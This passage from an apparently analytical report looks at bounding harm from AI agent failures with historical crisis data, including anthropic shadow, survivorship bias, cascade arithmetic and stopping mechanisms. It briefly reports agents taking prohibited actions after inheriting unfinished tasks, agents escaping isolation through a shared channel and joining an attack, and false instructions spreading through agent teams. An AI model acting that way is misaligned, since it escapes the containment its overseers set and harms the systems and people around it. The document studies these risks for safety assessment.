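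Output also tends to fall when other serious harms occur. Barro and Ursúa rank the Second World War, the deadliest war on record in absolute numbers, as the worst economic disaster since 1870. *Is there a link between all-cause mortality and economic fluctuations?* notes that downturns brought malnutrition and starvation in earlier centuries but may improve health in highly industrialised countries. Output is therefore a reasonable first guide to the harm done by wars and by slumps in poor societies, but a bad guide to deaths in a modern recession.

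### Matching the measure to the claim

A bound should use the same unit as the harm it is meant to rule out. If someone claims that trading agents will not cause another Great Depression, output loss is the right measure, provided they state the trend it is measured against and the number of years it covers. A claim that grain-buying agents will not cause mass starvation needs a limit on excess deaths, based on records that include famines.

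The general claim that agents will do no more harm than past crises did needs separate limits for lost output and deaths, and it fails if either limit is exceeded. If the two were added together in dollars, the total could be low even if many poor people died, as long as little output was lost.

Past crises give no usable limit on the loss of human influence, so anyone who claims that they bound the harm from AI agent failures should say that the claim excludes this loss. It can still be monitored. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. A steady rise in all three during an economic boom would be a warning sign that output figures would miss.

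## Correcting for disasters missing from the record

Every bound drawn from history relies on a list of past crises. That list may leave out the worst ones for three reasons, each of which needs its own correction. There may have been no survivors to study them, survivors may have kept no records or lost them, or researchers may have gathered data only on countries, markets and companies that still exist.

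### Disasters that leave no observers

People can only study histories in which somebody survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this makes very lethal dangers, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, look rarer than they are. The anthropic shadow is the paper's name for the part of history that nobody could be alive to observe.

Their simplest model has one possible disaster, which happens with probability P. If it happens, observers survive with probability Q. There are then two ways for observers to exist today. Either the disaster never happened, which has probability 1 − P, or it happened and they survived, which has probability PQ. So the probability that survivors find the disaster in their past is:

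PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If 1,000 planets each face a disaster with probability P = 0.5, and observers survive it with probability Q = 0.1, the disaster misses 500 planets and strikes the other 500, where observers survive on only 50. Of the 550 planets with observers, 50, or about 9%, have the disaster in their past. The true probability was 50%, 5.5 times as high.

The gap depends heavily on Q. With P still at 0.5, the formula gives:

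| Chance that observers survive the disaster (Q) | Share of survivors with the disaster in their past | True probability divided by that share |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 50% | 1.0005 |
| 90% | 47% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 50.5 |

As Q approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical frequencies deserve no confidence for events that would certainly kill everyone. They apply this to the well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe because cosmic rays have struck the Earth and Moon for 4.5 billion years at higher energies than any accelerator reaches. They reply that nobody would be here to make the argument if a collision had destroyed the planet.

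### Whether survival counts as evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors will probably find fewer disasters in their past than the true rate would suggest. But he argues that their survival is also evidence, because it is much more likely if disasters are rare. He concludes that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is still a good estimate of the true rate.

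Suppose a planet has lasted 110 periods with 10 eruptions, and observers had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. The observed frequency is 1 in 11, or about 9% per period. Multiplying it by 5.5 would put the true chance of an eruption at 50% per period. But the chance of observers surviving all 110 periods would be less than 1 in 10²⁸ at that rate, compared with about 1 in 12,000 at a rate of 1 in 11. Their survival is therefore very strong evidence against the higher rate.

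The algebra shows why the cancellation is exact. Let p be the chance of an eruption in each period and q the chance of surviving one. The probability of k eruptions in n periods, all of them survived, is proportional to:

pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

The last factor does not contain p, so it does not affect which eruption rate fits best. The rest is the formula for the probability of k heads in n tosses of a biased coin, and the value of p that fits best is k/n, the observed frequency. The more general model in *Anthropic Shadow* contains an expression of the same form, which suggests that the correction factor of 5.5 does not follow even from the paper's own assumptions.

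Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill sees that Earth has had a certain number of eruptions and that life survived them, and she has no reason to correct the frequency. Jack knows the same facts, and Thomas can find no reason why Jack should reach a different answer merely because he lives on Earth.

The dispute is about whether our own existence counts as evidence. The correction makes sense only if we take our existence for granted and then ask what the past should look like. Thomas instead treats the survival of life as an ordinary discovery about the world. He compares two studies of diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians learns little about their diet from the fact that none of them died young of a heart attack. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, she would have learned a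 good deal about their diet.

*Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) supports Thomas on the main point. In its model of life on other planets, observers learn something from the fact that they exist, even though they could never have observed their own nonexistence.

In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) defends the idea of an anthropic shadow. He imagines a catastrophe that sterilises half of all Earth-like planets every 100 million years. Earth would then have had about a 1 in 35 trillion chance of surviving for 4.5 billion years, but any observers would have to be on one of the surviving planets. Turchin accepts that observers are more likely to be in a universe where such catastrophes are rarer, but thinks all habitable planets share some minimum level of hidden danger. Natural disasters would probably still leave humanity millions of years, so he worries more about small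 human actions that set off an overdue catastrophe, as a pin bursts an overfilled balloon.

The existence of many planets complicates Thomas's case, but apparently not by much. In Rose's forum thread *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), commenters Trammell and Lukas Finnveden worked through an example. An observer thinks the chance of catastrophe after the first period is equally likely to be 50% or 10%, and then survives into the second. One common rule for reasoning from one's own existence treats the observer as a random pick from all the observers in their world, and another also favours worlds with more observers. With one planet, both rules lower the probability of the more dangerous case from 50% to 36%. With two planets, the first rule gives 39% and the second still gives 36%. A complete anthropic shadow would leave it at 50%, which Trammell thought would require a rule that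 nobody endorses.

Philosophers and astronomers still disagree about these rules. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose a rule that takes into account both the reasoner's existence and the chance of being that particular observer among all who exist. They argue that it gives the same substantive conclusions whichever group of observers one starts from, provided the group is large enough. That would remove a main source of disagreement, but they leave the formal proof for later work.

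Thomas seems to have the better argument, and even a method designed to avoid the anthropic shadow can give an answer fairly similar to his. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) sought an upper bound on the rate of cosmic catastrophes without relying on Earth's survival. They used Earth's formation date, since frequent catastrophes would make observers more likely to have evolved on an older planet. By Thomas's account, their method implies with 95% confidence that such events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. His own calculation, which counts survival as evidence, gives 4.5 billion.

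The dispute rarely matters for a bound on agent failures. Q is the chance that a disaster leaves any observers, not the share of people who survive it. A banking collapse or a blackout leaves almost everyone alive, so Q is practically 1 and the record needs no correction. Even the eruption of Toba 74,000 years ago, which may have cut the human population to about 1,000, left survivors whose descendants could find its ash.

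The anthropic shadow could matter for a claim that agents will not cause human extinction, but agents are so new that their record provides little evidence about extinction, with or without a correction for the shadow. Thomas's argument does support Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bound on natural extinction, because he concludes that the bound needed no correction for observer bias.

### Disasters that nobody recorded

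Far more often, people survived a crisis but left no usable account of it. Old records burn or rot, and many societies never counted their dead or measured their output. People who compile crisis data also tend to miss events in places whose languages they don't read. Physical evidence disappears too, as when erosion wears away old impact craters.

There are several ways to test for missing events, though none of them can say exactly what is missing.

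The simplest check for missing events is to plot the number of events over time, separately for large and small ones. If small famines seem to become much more common while large ones do not, better reporting is the likely explanation. Jacob Steinhardt suspected reporting bias behind the apparent rise in catastrophes on his list. But a rising count can also reflect a real increase. For example, bank failures might well increase as the number of banks grows.

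Another test compares the number of events of different sizes. If the tail index is 1, losses above $1 billion should be ten times as common as losses above $10 billion. A list with only three times as many probably omits many of the smaller ones. An analyst who overlooks this will estimate too low a tail index and expect too many giant losses. If the largest events are missing instead, the analyst will estimate too high a tail index and set the bound too low.

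Researchers can also estimate how many crises are missing from the record by comparing two independently compiled lists. Suppose one has 60 crises, the other has 40, and 30 appear on both. The second list includes half of the crises on the first, so it probably includes about half of all crises, which puts the total at around 80. The two lists together contain only 70, so about ten are missing from both. Famous crises tend to appear on every list, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

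When one kind of evidence has disappeared, another may survive. A historian can check chronicles of famine against burial registers. For asteroid impacts, the Moon should have a better record than the Earth because its surface erodes far more slowly. Ćirković and colleagues point out that this check is limited, because scientists cannot yet date large numbers of lunar craters precisely and most of the big ones come from an unusual period about 4 billion years ago.

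If half of all crises are missing at random, there is a 50% chance that the worst one is among them. How much this changes the bound depends on the tail index a, because doubling the number of crises multiplies the median size of the largest by 2^(1/a). The median is 1.4 times as large if a is 2, twice as large if a is 1 and four times as large if a is 0.5. These figures are probably too high where large crises leave more records than small ones, but could be too low where the worst crises also destroyed the archives.

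Early agent failures may be missing from the record because companies keep them private. A company whose purchasing agents briefly emptied a supplier's warehouse has little reason to disclose it, so a database built from news reports would contain mainly the failures that outsiders noticed.

### Data from survivors only

Finance has some of the best measurements of how missing failures distort data. Investment funds that do badly tend to close, so a list of today's funds overstates the industry's past performance. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, 1997) reports one estimate that including only funds that lasted ten years raised the average return by 1.4 percentage points a year. Another estimate was 0.8 points, and two studies of the shares that funds held found only 0.2.

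Whole stock markets can disappear too, for example after a revolution. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, studied how this affects the measured returns of the markets that remain. In their model, prices move randomly around an upward trend, and a market closes for good if its prices fall to a certain floor. The markets still open today never had enough bad luck to reach that floor, so their past returns are higher than investors could reasonably have expected at the start.

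In *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History*, a later account published by NBER, Goetzmann notes that the bias grows as the floor rises. Suppose, for example, that prices have a trend of 2% a year and a volatility of 20%. Let m be today's price divided by the price at which the market would close. With these numbers, the chance that the market eventually closes is 1/m, and the expected growth at today's price among markets that never close is 2% × (m + 1)/(m − 1).

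| Market closes if prices fall to | Chance that it eventually closes | Growth among markets that never close |
|---|---|---|
| Half of today's level | 50% | 6% a year |
| A fifth | 20% | 3% a year |
| A tenth | 10% | 2.4% a year |

Brown and colleagues also found that survival can create a false link between risk and reward. A very volatile market is more likely to close unless it is lucky, so the volatile markets that survive tend to show high returns.

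This work led Goetzmann and his co-authors to wonder whether survivorship explains the equity premium puzzle, the fact that American shares have beaten safe investments by more than standard theories predict. The United States might simply be one of the lucky markets. Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, think this unlikely, because a large bias would require an unrealistically high chance of market failure. In the table, for example, survival triples the growth rate only if half of all such markets eventually close, and adds very little if a tenth do.

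Li and Xu's reply works well for average returns but not for a worst case. If one market in ten closes for good, the average among the other nine may be nearly right, but a list of survivors omits the worst loss. Anyone who uses stock market history to bound the harm from trading agents should worry about the missing market even if it has little effect on the average.

Crisis databases have a similar weakness when they require long, unbroken statistics, because collapsing states often stop publishing them. Barro and Ursúa's data on economic disasters, for instance, have no figures for Russia.

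The remedy is to choose the sample without regard to which cases survived. A researcher could list every stock exchange open in 1900, follow each one forward, and record a closure as a loss instead of missing data. The same method would work for agents. A regulator could register every large deployment when it starts and keep it in the data after its owner shuts it down or goes bankrupt.

### Systems that earlier failures had repaired

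Even a complete record could make new agent populations look safer than they are, because most of it describes losses in systems that people had already repaired after earlier failures. Banks in 2008 operated under rules that governments had written after earlier panics, including deposit insurance, which gives savers less reason to join a run. Power companies likewise change their equipment and procedures after large blackouts.

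In a simple model, a new system has 100 hidden faults. Each would cause a failure about once in 50 years, but engineers repair it permanently after its first failure. The system has about two failures in its first year and averages about one every six years between its 101st and 150th years. An analyst who used only the later data to predict failures in a brand-new system would underestimate its first-year failure rate by a factor of nearly 12.

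In practice, some repairs fail and others introduce new faults. Some old repairs also apply to new agents. For example, a circuit breaker on a stock exchange pauses trading whether the sellers are people or programs. Agents that hire one another or rent computers from several firms may have far fewer such protections. Their designers can study failures in banking and electricity, but those failures can't teach them how to repair faults that no earlier system had.

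The fairest comparison for a new agent population may therefore be the early decades of banking or electric power. Those decades also have the poorest records, so an analyst who samples them to avoid one bias makes under-reporting a bigger problem in the sample.

### Signs that a dataset is incomplete

Anyone building or judging a bound can check the underlying data for these signs:

- The number of small events rises steeply towards the present, but the number of large ones does not.
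- Most events come from a few countries with good archives, or from sources in one language.
- Just above the minimum size for inclusion, there are fewer events than the pattern among larger ones would predict.
- A second, independent list contains many events that the first one lacks.
- Gaps in the figures coincide with wars, revolutions or bankruptcies.
- Every country, market or company in the data still exists.
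- The series begins just after a major reform, so it contains no failures of the unreformed system.
- The organisations that suffered the failures decided which ones to report.
- Adding a few newly discovered events changes the worst case or the tail index substantially.

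## Checking whether past stopping mechanisms still work

Even a complete record of past crises shows only how large each one grew before something stopped it. A cascade among AI agents could grow larger if whatever stopped the earlier ones no longer works.

Most cascades end early because each failure causes fewer than one further failure on average. If that average is R, the first failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. When R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is:

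1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

With R at 0.9, the average cascade involves 10 failures. Raising R by 10%, to 0.99, increases that average to 100. If R is 1 or more, the average has no limit, and a cascade that takes hold ends only when nothing is left to fail or something brings R below 1.

Such a change is hard to notice because typical cascades stay much the same. Suppose the number of further failures that each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent chance events. When R = 0.9, about 41% of cascades end with the first failure, and when R = 0.99, about 37% do. But the share exceeding 1,000 failures rises from less than 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 60.

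In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) apply this model to AI agents. R is the number of other agents a failing agent passes its plan to before something corrects or isolates it, multiplied by the chance that each recipient adopts the plan. They tested four language models on 20 tasks. The models took a prohibited action in 0–5% of ordinary runs, but in 40–95% of runs where they took over an unfinished task already heading towards one.

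If 40% of recipients adopt a bad plan, R passes 1 once each failing agent hands the plan to more than 2.5 others on average. At 95%, the threshold falls to just over one. These figures are only illustrative, because Wu and colleagues used artificial bad plans and tested a single handoff, so they did not show that agents would keep passing such plans on.

Natural stops lower R without anyone deciding, in the middle of a crisis, to step in.

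### Running out of vulnerable units

An epidemic slows as it spreads because more of the people each patient meets have already had the disease. Suppose that each case would infect R others if nobody were immune, and that everyone who recovers becomes immune. If a share z of the population eventually catches the disease, the average person meets it R × z times, and the chance of escaping every time is e^(−Rz). The people who escape make up the remaining share, so:

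1 − z = e^(−Rz)

| R | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

When R is 2, new infections start to fall once half the population has caught the disease, but the cases already under way take the total to 80%. Running out of vulnerable hosts therefore stops the spread late, and it puts a low bound on harm only if the vulnerable group is small or R is barely above 1.

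The Slammer worm of 2003 nearly ran out of computers to infect. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers, at least 75,000 in all. The total was that low because the worm could only infect computers with a particular flaw in Microsoft's database software. They expected a worm that exploited a more common flaw to do far more harm.

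*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar outcome in an experiment with AI agents. The researchers planted one false statement, an outdated notice about a change of data source, in teams of agents built with six common software frameworks. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on it, even though some teams included a reviewer. The set-up made spread more likely because the false statement was in the first agent's own instructions, which an agent has more reason to trust than a passing message. Even so, the error stopped spreading in those five teams only because there were no more agents to reach.

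Agents that have failed may also become vulnerable again. Wu and colleagues note that resetting an agent clears its memory of the episode but doesn't change the underlying model, so the agent can fail again in the same way. In a simple epidemic model without immunity, the share of agents that are failing settles at 1 − 1/R. If R is 2 and nothing else changes, half of them would be failing at any time. Replacing failed agents with fresh copies would keep the cascade going, whereas repairing the shared flaw would protect agents as a vaccine does.

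### Spare capacity and thresholds

Many units can absorb some trouble before they fail. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) assumes that a unit fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours has failed. With a threshold of 20%, a bank with five borrowers fails after one default, while a bank with 50 borrowers can survive nine. More links can make a network safer because each neighbour matters less.

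Watts showed that a single failure can spread through a large network only if enough units would fail after losing one neighbour. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) simplifies this condition for networks in which every unit has the same threshold, meaning the share of its neighbours that must fail before it does. Very large cascades are possible when the threshold is below 1 divided by the average number of links per unit. With an average of ten links, a threshold above 10% should keep a single failure local.

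This protection can fail. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports simulations of 10,000 units in which one failure occasionally brought down the whole network, even though Watts's condition ruled this out. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that if enough units fail at the start, a large cascade follows regardless of the threshold. A flaw that many agents share could cause enough of them to fail at once.

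Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured the thresholds of AI agents directly in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, all using the small language model Mistral 7B. Each agent learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, then decided whether to share it too.

The agents had thresholds. In networks where each agent had an average of five contacts, between 6% and 21% of agents had to share a post at the outset before at least half the network did, depending on the post. But for a post about gun rights in a sparser network, an initial 1.6% of agents was enough for it to reach 73% of the network. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared that post, the agent passed it on 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts.

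Extra contacts protected these agents less than Watts's rule implies. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once about 30% of those contacts had shared it. At the same fraction, an agent with 152 contacts would have needed about 46 of them to share first, but 12 to 18 were enough. Sharing a post is much milder than failing, and the agents had instructions to maximise engagement, so these exact thresholds won't carry over to other tasks. The result still makes it risky to assume that a well-connected agent is hard to influence.

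Banks can have very little spare capacity. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) gives figures for Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank that lent to technology companies and failed in March 2023. It had $13 billion in liquid assets against $173 billion in deposits, so it could pay out about 7.5% of deposits before selling other assets, but depositors withdrew 24% in one day.

### Separation into islands

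Power grids can contain a failure by breaking apart. Protective equipment automatically disconnects overloaded lines, which sometimes leaves separate sections that can each balance their own supply and demand. In November 2006, continental Europe's grid split into three after an operator in northern Germany switched off a line so a ship could pass underneath. About 15 million households lost power, but most of the continent kept it, and operators rejoined the three parts in less than 40 minutes.

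Incompatible software or private networks could separate AI agents in the same way. Xie and colleagues studied teams of agents in which a supervisor passed messages between workers. They found that an error that began with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached only 10% or 16% of agents, depending on the framework, because it had to get past the supervisor first.

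However, isolated software systems may have connections that nobody intended. Wu and colleagues examined 14 set-ups for testing AI agents, most of which ran each agent in its own container, a walled-off software environment. In one popular tool, the default settings put two supposedly separate containers on the same network, and the team passed data from one to the other. Another tool gave each project its own network, which blocked the transfer. Agents can also find such connections themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation discovered a shared channel. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the channel joined an attack that others had started.

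*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) found no leading language model that spontaneously reacted against its neighbours' opinions. Such reactions might also create isolated groups, by splitting agents into opposing camps. Without them, a false belief is unlikely to meet a camp that rejects it.

### Low prices that attract buyers

When prices fall far enough, people with cash start to buy, and their buying slows the fall. On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost 22.6%. Over the next two days it regained more than half the points it had lost. Bargain hunters and companies buying back their own shares helped, but the US central bank had also promised to supply money to the financial system, so it is hard to know how much the buyers achieved by themselves.

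Buyers looking for bargains can stop a fall in prices only if they have money and aren't in the same trouble as the sellers. Trading agents could look for bargains all night, which might make this mechanism work better than before. But running more copies of them wouldn't add buying power unless their owner provided more cash. If their risk limits all required them to sell at once, there might be no buyers at any reasonable price.

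Simulations can assume that these buyers will be there. Rajan and Ruaño let each bank sell its assets at a fixed discount of 10–15%, no matter how much it has to sell. In a real panic the discount would probably grow, so a bank that survives in the simulation might fail in practice.

Many harms, such as a corrupted hospital database, have no price that could attract buyers seeking a profit. In a famine, the price of food rises instead of falling, and in Bangladesh in 1974 traders seem to have bought more rice because they expected it to become even more expensive.

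### Slow transport, closing hours and clogged channels

Delay can stop a cascade if the failing units recover, or lose contact with others, before they do more damage. Otherwise it only gives people more time to respond. In September 2008, depositors took about $17 billion out of the American bank Washington Mutual over ten days. In 2023, they took about $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank in one day. Rajan and Ruaño argue that online banking has removed many of the frictions that used to slow runs, such as queues at branches. Regulators seized both banks, but they had far less time to prepare in 2023.

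The same simulation shows how easily a model can overstate the effect of delay. It lets a bank process withdrawals worth at most 10% of its original deposits per round, and requests above that limit disappear. An agent that manages a company's cash would repeat the request each round, including at night and on weekends. Closing hours would still help if the bank stopped processing payments. A deliberate halt can have a similar effect, as did the pause that ended the Flash Crash of 2010.

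A small technical change can make computer worms spread much faster. Code Red, which spread in 2001, had to wait for an answer from each address it tried, and the number of infected machines doubled about every 37 minutes. Slammer did not have to wait, and *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, which would take about ten hours at Code Red's pace and just over two minutes at Slammer's initial pace.

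Slammer's own traffic then slowed its spread. After about three minutes, its copies were sending more than 55 million probes a second, and many networks had no bandwidth left for more. The slowdown came too late to protect most vulnerable machines. Administrators began filtering out the worm's traffic within an hour, but by then nearly all of those machines were infected.

A clogged channel also harms everyone else who uses it. Slammer carried no destructive code, so most of its damage came from congestion, which disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call centre's data terminals. Agents that flooded a cloud service might likewise slow themselves down while locking out the engineers trying to stop them. They could also move to another provider, as the companies' agents do in the fictional cascade on Bruce Schneier's website, and congest that one too.

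### The case that the stops will hold

AI agents are in some ways easier to contain than a worm. A worm runs for free on its victims' computers, but each copy of an agent that uses a large language model needs expensive hardware or a paid account. If an owner caps spending at $1,000 and each copy costs $5 an hour, the copies can run for a combined 200 hours.

Permissions limit what each agent can damage, and rate limits reduce R directly. Suppose a failing agent contacts 20 others before its owner shuts it down, and each contact has a 10% chance of causing another failure. Each failure then causes two more on average, so R is 2. A limit of five contacts would cut R to 0.5, and the average cascade would involve two failures, including the first.

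Some evidence suggests that agents also limit trouble on their own. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Hostile posts early in a discussion led to more conflict in the replies, but the agents rarely escalated a quarrel and usually stopped responding. This is encouraging for arguments, but an agent that places orders or moves money may be less free to stop.

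In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which two or three language models revised an answer one after another. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.42 to 0.27, while factual accuracy slipped from 0.79 to 0.77. Errors therefore seemed to shrink as they passed from model to model, whereas accuracy collapsed when Hammond and colleagues made a model rewrite news articles repeatedly.

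Much of the improvement may come from the order of the models. In the main results, each model's average score equals the average for one position in the chain, which suggests that the models always ran in the same order. The last model had the lowest score for unsupported claims, so it could have produced a better answer without correcting the earlier ones. A test with the order reversed would help to show whether it did.

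Assessors can inspect technical limits, which makes them a better basis for a bound than agents' good behaviour. But these limits usually apply to one owner or one service. A million owners who each keep to a $1,000 cap could still spend $1 billion in a single cascade. Owners also have reasons to raise their limits as agents prove useful, so assessors should state which limits a bound relies on and stop using the bound when those limits change.

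### Rescues and the losses they hide

Governments ended many of the financial crises on record by lending to banks, guaranteeing deposits or taking over failing firms. Using the final losses from those crises as a bound therefore assumes that somebody will intervene again, at least as fast and with enough money.

The run on Silicon Valley Bank stopped at 24% of deposits because regulators seized the bank the next day. Nobody knows how much more depositors would have withdrawn. Rajan and Ruaño's main simulation has regulators seize the same bank once withdrawals pass 25%, and First Republic, another American bank, once they pass 35%. The simulated runs end at 30% and 40%, respectively. Those totals depend mostly on the seizure rule, so they are poor evidence about where a run would stop on its own.

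A better method is to record a rescued crisis as a minimum, for example "at least 24%". Statisticians call such a figure censored. For losses that follow a power law above some minimum size, the usual estimate of the tail index is:

tail index = number of crises ÷ sum of log(loss ÷ minimum size)

To allow for rescues, an analyst keeps every crisis in the sum in the denominator but counts only those that ended naturally for the numerator. If rescues cut half of the crises short, the estimated tail index halves. An index of 2 would fall to 1, and the chance that a new record is at least ten times the old one would rise from 1% to 10%.

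This correction assumes that rescues are equally likely whatever size a crisis would have reached. Governments probably intervene more often when they expect a larger crisis, in which case even the lower index is too high.

Rescuing a failing agent population may also be harder than rescuing a bank. A central bank can lend a bank money overnight, but money won't repair a faulty instruction that has spread through several cloud companies in different countries. Someone would need the authority to shut the agents down and a way to keep essential services running without them.

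### Testing the stops together

An assessor can estimate R from small failures, without waiting for a disaster. Rearranging the first formula gives R = 1 − 1/(average cascade size). If the average grows from 10 failures to 20, R has risen from 0.90 to 0.95, which is half the distance to 1, where cascades can grow without limit. The estimate requires logs that show which failure caused which. If one bad update makes a hundred agents fail together, counting them as a cascade of a hundred would distort the estimate, because the agents did not cause each other's failures.

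Switching off one stop at a time in a simulation is useful, but it can understate the risk when several stops fail together. Rajan and Ruaño tested three routes by which trouble at Silicon Valley Bank could reach First Republic, using a simple decision rule in place of a language model. First Republic failed in 20% of runs when the only route was depositors who linked the two banks, in 5% when it was news of Silicon Valley Bank's trouble, and in 5% when it was contact among First Republic's own depositors. With all three routes open, it failed in 85%.

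They ran only 20 simulations of each case, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the jump is too large to be due to chance. First Republic survived most runs when the setting for how strongly bad news spilled over was below about 0.10, and failed in most when it was higher. The team's estimate of this setting, based on Twitter activity in March 2023, was 0.30.

A bound on harm that relies on several stopping mechanisms needs a test in which more than one of them fails. For trading agents, the test might simulate a night when buyers have withdrawn and the exchange stays open. For agents that run company software, it might simulate heavy network traffic that keeps engineers from intervening while failed agents keep restarting.

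## Checking for human adjustment and error correction

People often limit a crisis before a government acts. They notice danger, change their habits, ignore rules that have stopped making sense and find substitutes for what they can no longer get. Recorded losses are those that remained after these adjustments. A bound based on those losses therefore assumes that people would adjust just as well in a crisis among AI agents, or that the agents would adjust on their behalf.

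### What people did without a plan

The spring of 2020 is an unusually good period for measuring human adjustment, because Covid reached neighbouring places that had different laws. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used mobile phone data to count customer visits to more than 2.25 million American businesses. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and mid-April. Many states and counties had ordered people to stay at home, so a simple comparison of places with and without orders makes the orders look responsible for most of the fall.

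Goolsbee and Syverson instead compared similar businesses in the same commuting area but on opposite sides of a legal boundary. For example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island had a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the border in Iowa, did not. Visits fell sharply on both sides. The orders accounted for only about 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall, and most of the rest seems to have been people's own choice.

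Fear of infection is the likely reason. Visits started to fall before most orders took effect, and they fell further where more people had died. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones of the same type. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%.

The method may miss part of the orders' effect. If the order in Illinois also alarmed people in Iowa, the comparison would count their caution as voluntary. Goolsbee and Syverson also cite a study in which Gupta and colleagues attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state policy, although they couldn't rule out that job losses had begun earlier.

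This caution reduced infections, but businesses lost a sale each time someone stayed away. A bound on deaths based on 2020 therefore holds only if people are as careful again, while a bound on lost output already includes the output lost to their caution. People were also less careful than would have been best for everyone. In Chicago Booth's *Algorithms and AI Can Make Hiring More Diverse*, a round-up of research, Syverson notes that people take precautions only until the inconvenience outweighs the benefit to themselves, and that benefit excludes much of the harm to anyone they might infect.

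Russians adapted to the collapse of the 1990s partly by growing food. Households grew about two-thirds of the country's potatoes in 1990 and about 90% in 1995, mostly on small plots, and the total harvest went up. Firms without cash traded goods directly, and barter rose from about 5% of industrial sales in 1992 to around half in 1998. Barter kept factories open, but many workers received their wages in goods and the state lost tax revenue. The plots may help explain why the collapse brought no general food shortage, but they did not prevent the millions of extra deaths.

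Improvising matters most when equipment fails in a way no manual covers. In March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling of three of the four reactors at Fukushima Daini, a Japanese nuclear plant a few miles south of the one that melted down. One outside power line still worked. About 200 workers carried roughly 9 kilometres of heavy cable by hand to connect the pumps to a working supply, and managers changed the order of work when a different reactor became the most urgent. They restored cooling on March 14, and all four reactors were in safe shutdown by the next morning.

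At Fukushima Daiichi, the plant that did melt down, the manager Masao Yoshida pretended to obey an instruction to stop pumping seawater into a reactor but kept pumping. Much of the water never reached the fuel, so his disobedience may have achieved less than people first thought. Breaking rules can also cause a disaster. Operators at Chernobyl had disabled safety systems for a test before the reactor exploded in 1986.

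### When adjustment makes a crisis worse

People also hoard, panic and run on banks. Suppose drivers in a town keep their tanks half full on average and use a tenth of a tank a day. If a rumour of a shortage sends them all to fill up at once, they want five days of fuel in one day. The pumps run dry even though supply hasn't fallen, and the empty pumps seem to confirm the rumour. Something similar happened in Britain in September 2021. A few filling stations closed because there weren't enough delivery drivers, and within days the trade body for independent stations reported that about two-thirds of its members had run out of fuel.

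Adjustment can steady or destabilise a system, depending on how one person's response changes the next person's incentives. A shopper who avoids a crowded shop makes it less crowded, so others have less reason to stay away. Growing potatoes also has a steadying effect, because it leaves more food for other people. But a depositor who withdraws money from a weak bank makes it weaker, which gives others more reason to leave, and buying extra rice leaves less food for other people.

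Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) compared the two situations in laboratory markets. Six people forecast a price for 50 rounds and earned more when their forecasts were accurate. The average forecast also helped to set the price. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, give the two rules, which are as follows if one leaves out small random changes:

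Reinforcing market: price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3)

Offsetting market: price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast)

In both markets, a forecast of 60 produces a price of 60. If everyone forecasts 70, the price in the offsetting market is about 50.5, and the forecasters learn immediately that they were wrong by nearly 20. In the reinforcing market, the price is about 69.5, so their forecasts look almost perfect and they have little reason to change them, even though the price is well above 60.

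Heemeijer and colleagues found that prices settled quickly in the offsetting markets, while in the reinforcing markets they were likely to swing widely and stay away from 60 for long periods. People correct a shared mistake much more easily when it soon harms them.

The rules of a system can change how people respond to a crisis. Deposit insurance, for example, gives depositors less reason to join a bank run. An assessor who counts on human adjustment should therefore check that the rules that made it helpful in the past will also apply to the agents.

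### Agents in the same markets

Language models have now played these games too, in experiments by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two early OpenAI models. Prices settled faster in the offsetting market than in the reinforcing one, as they do with people, but the agents' strategies varied less than people's.

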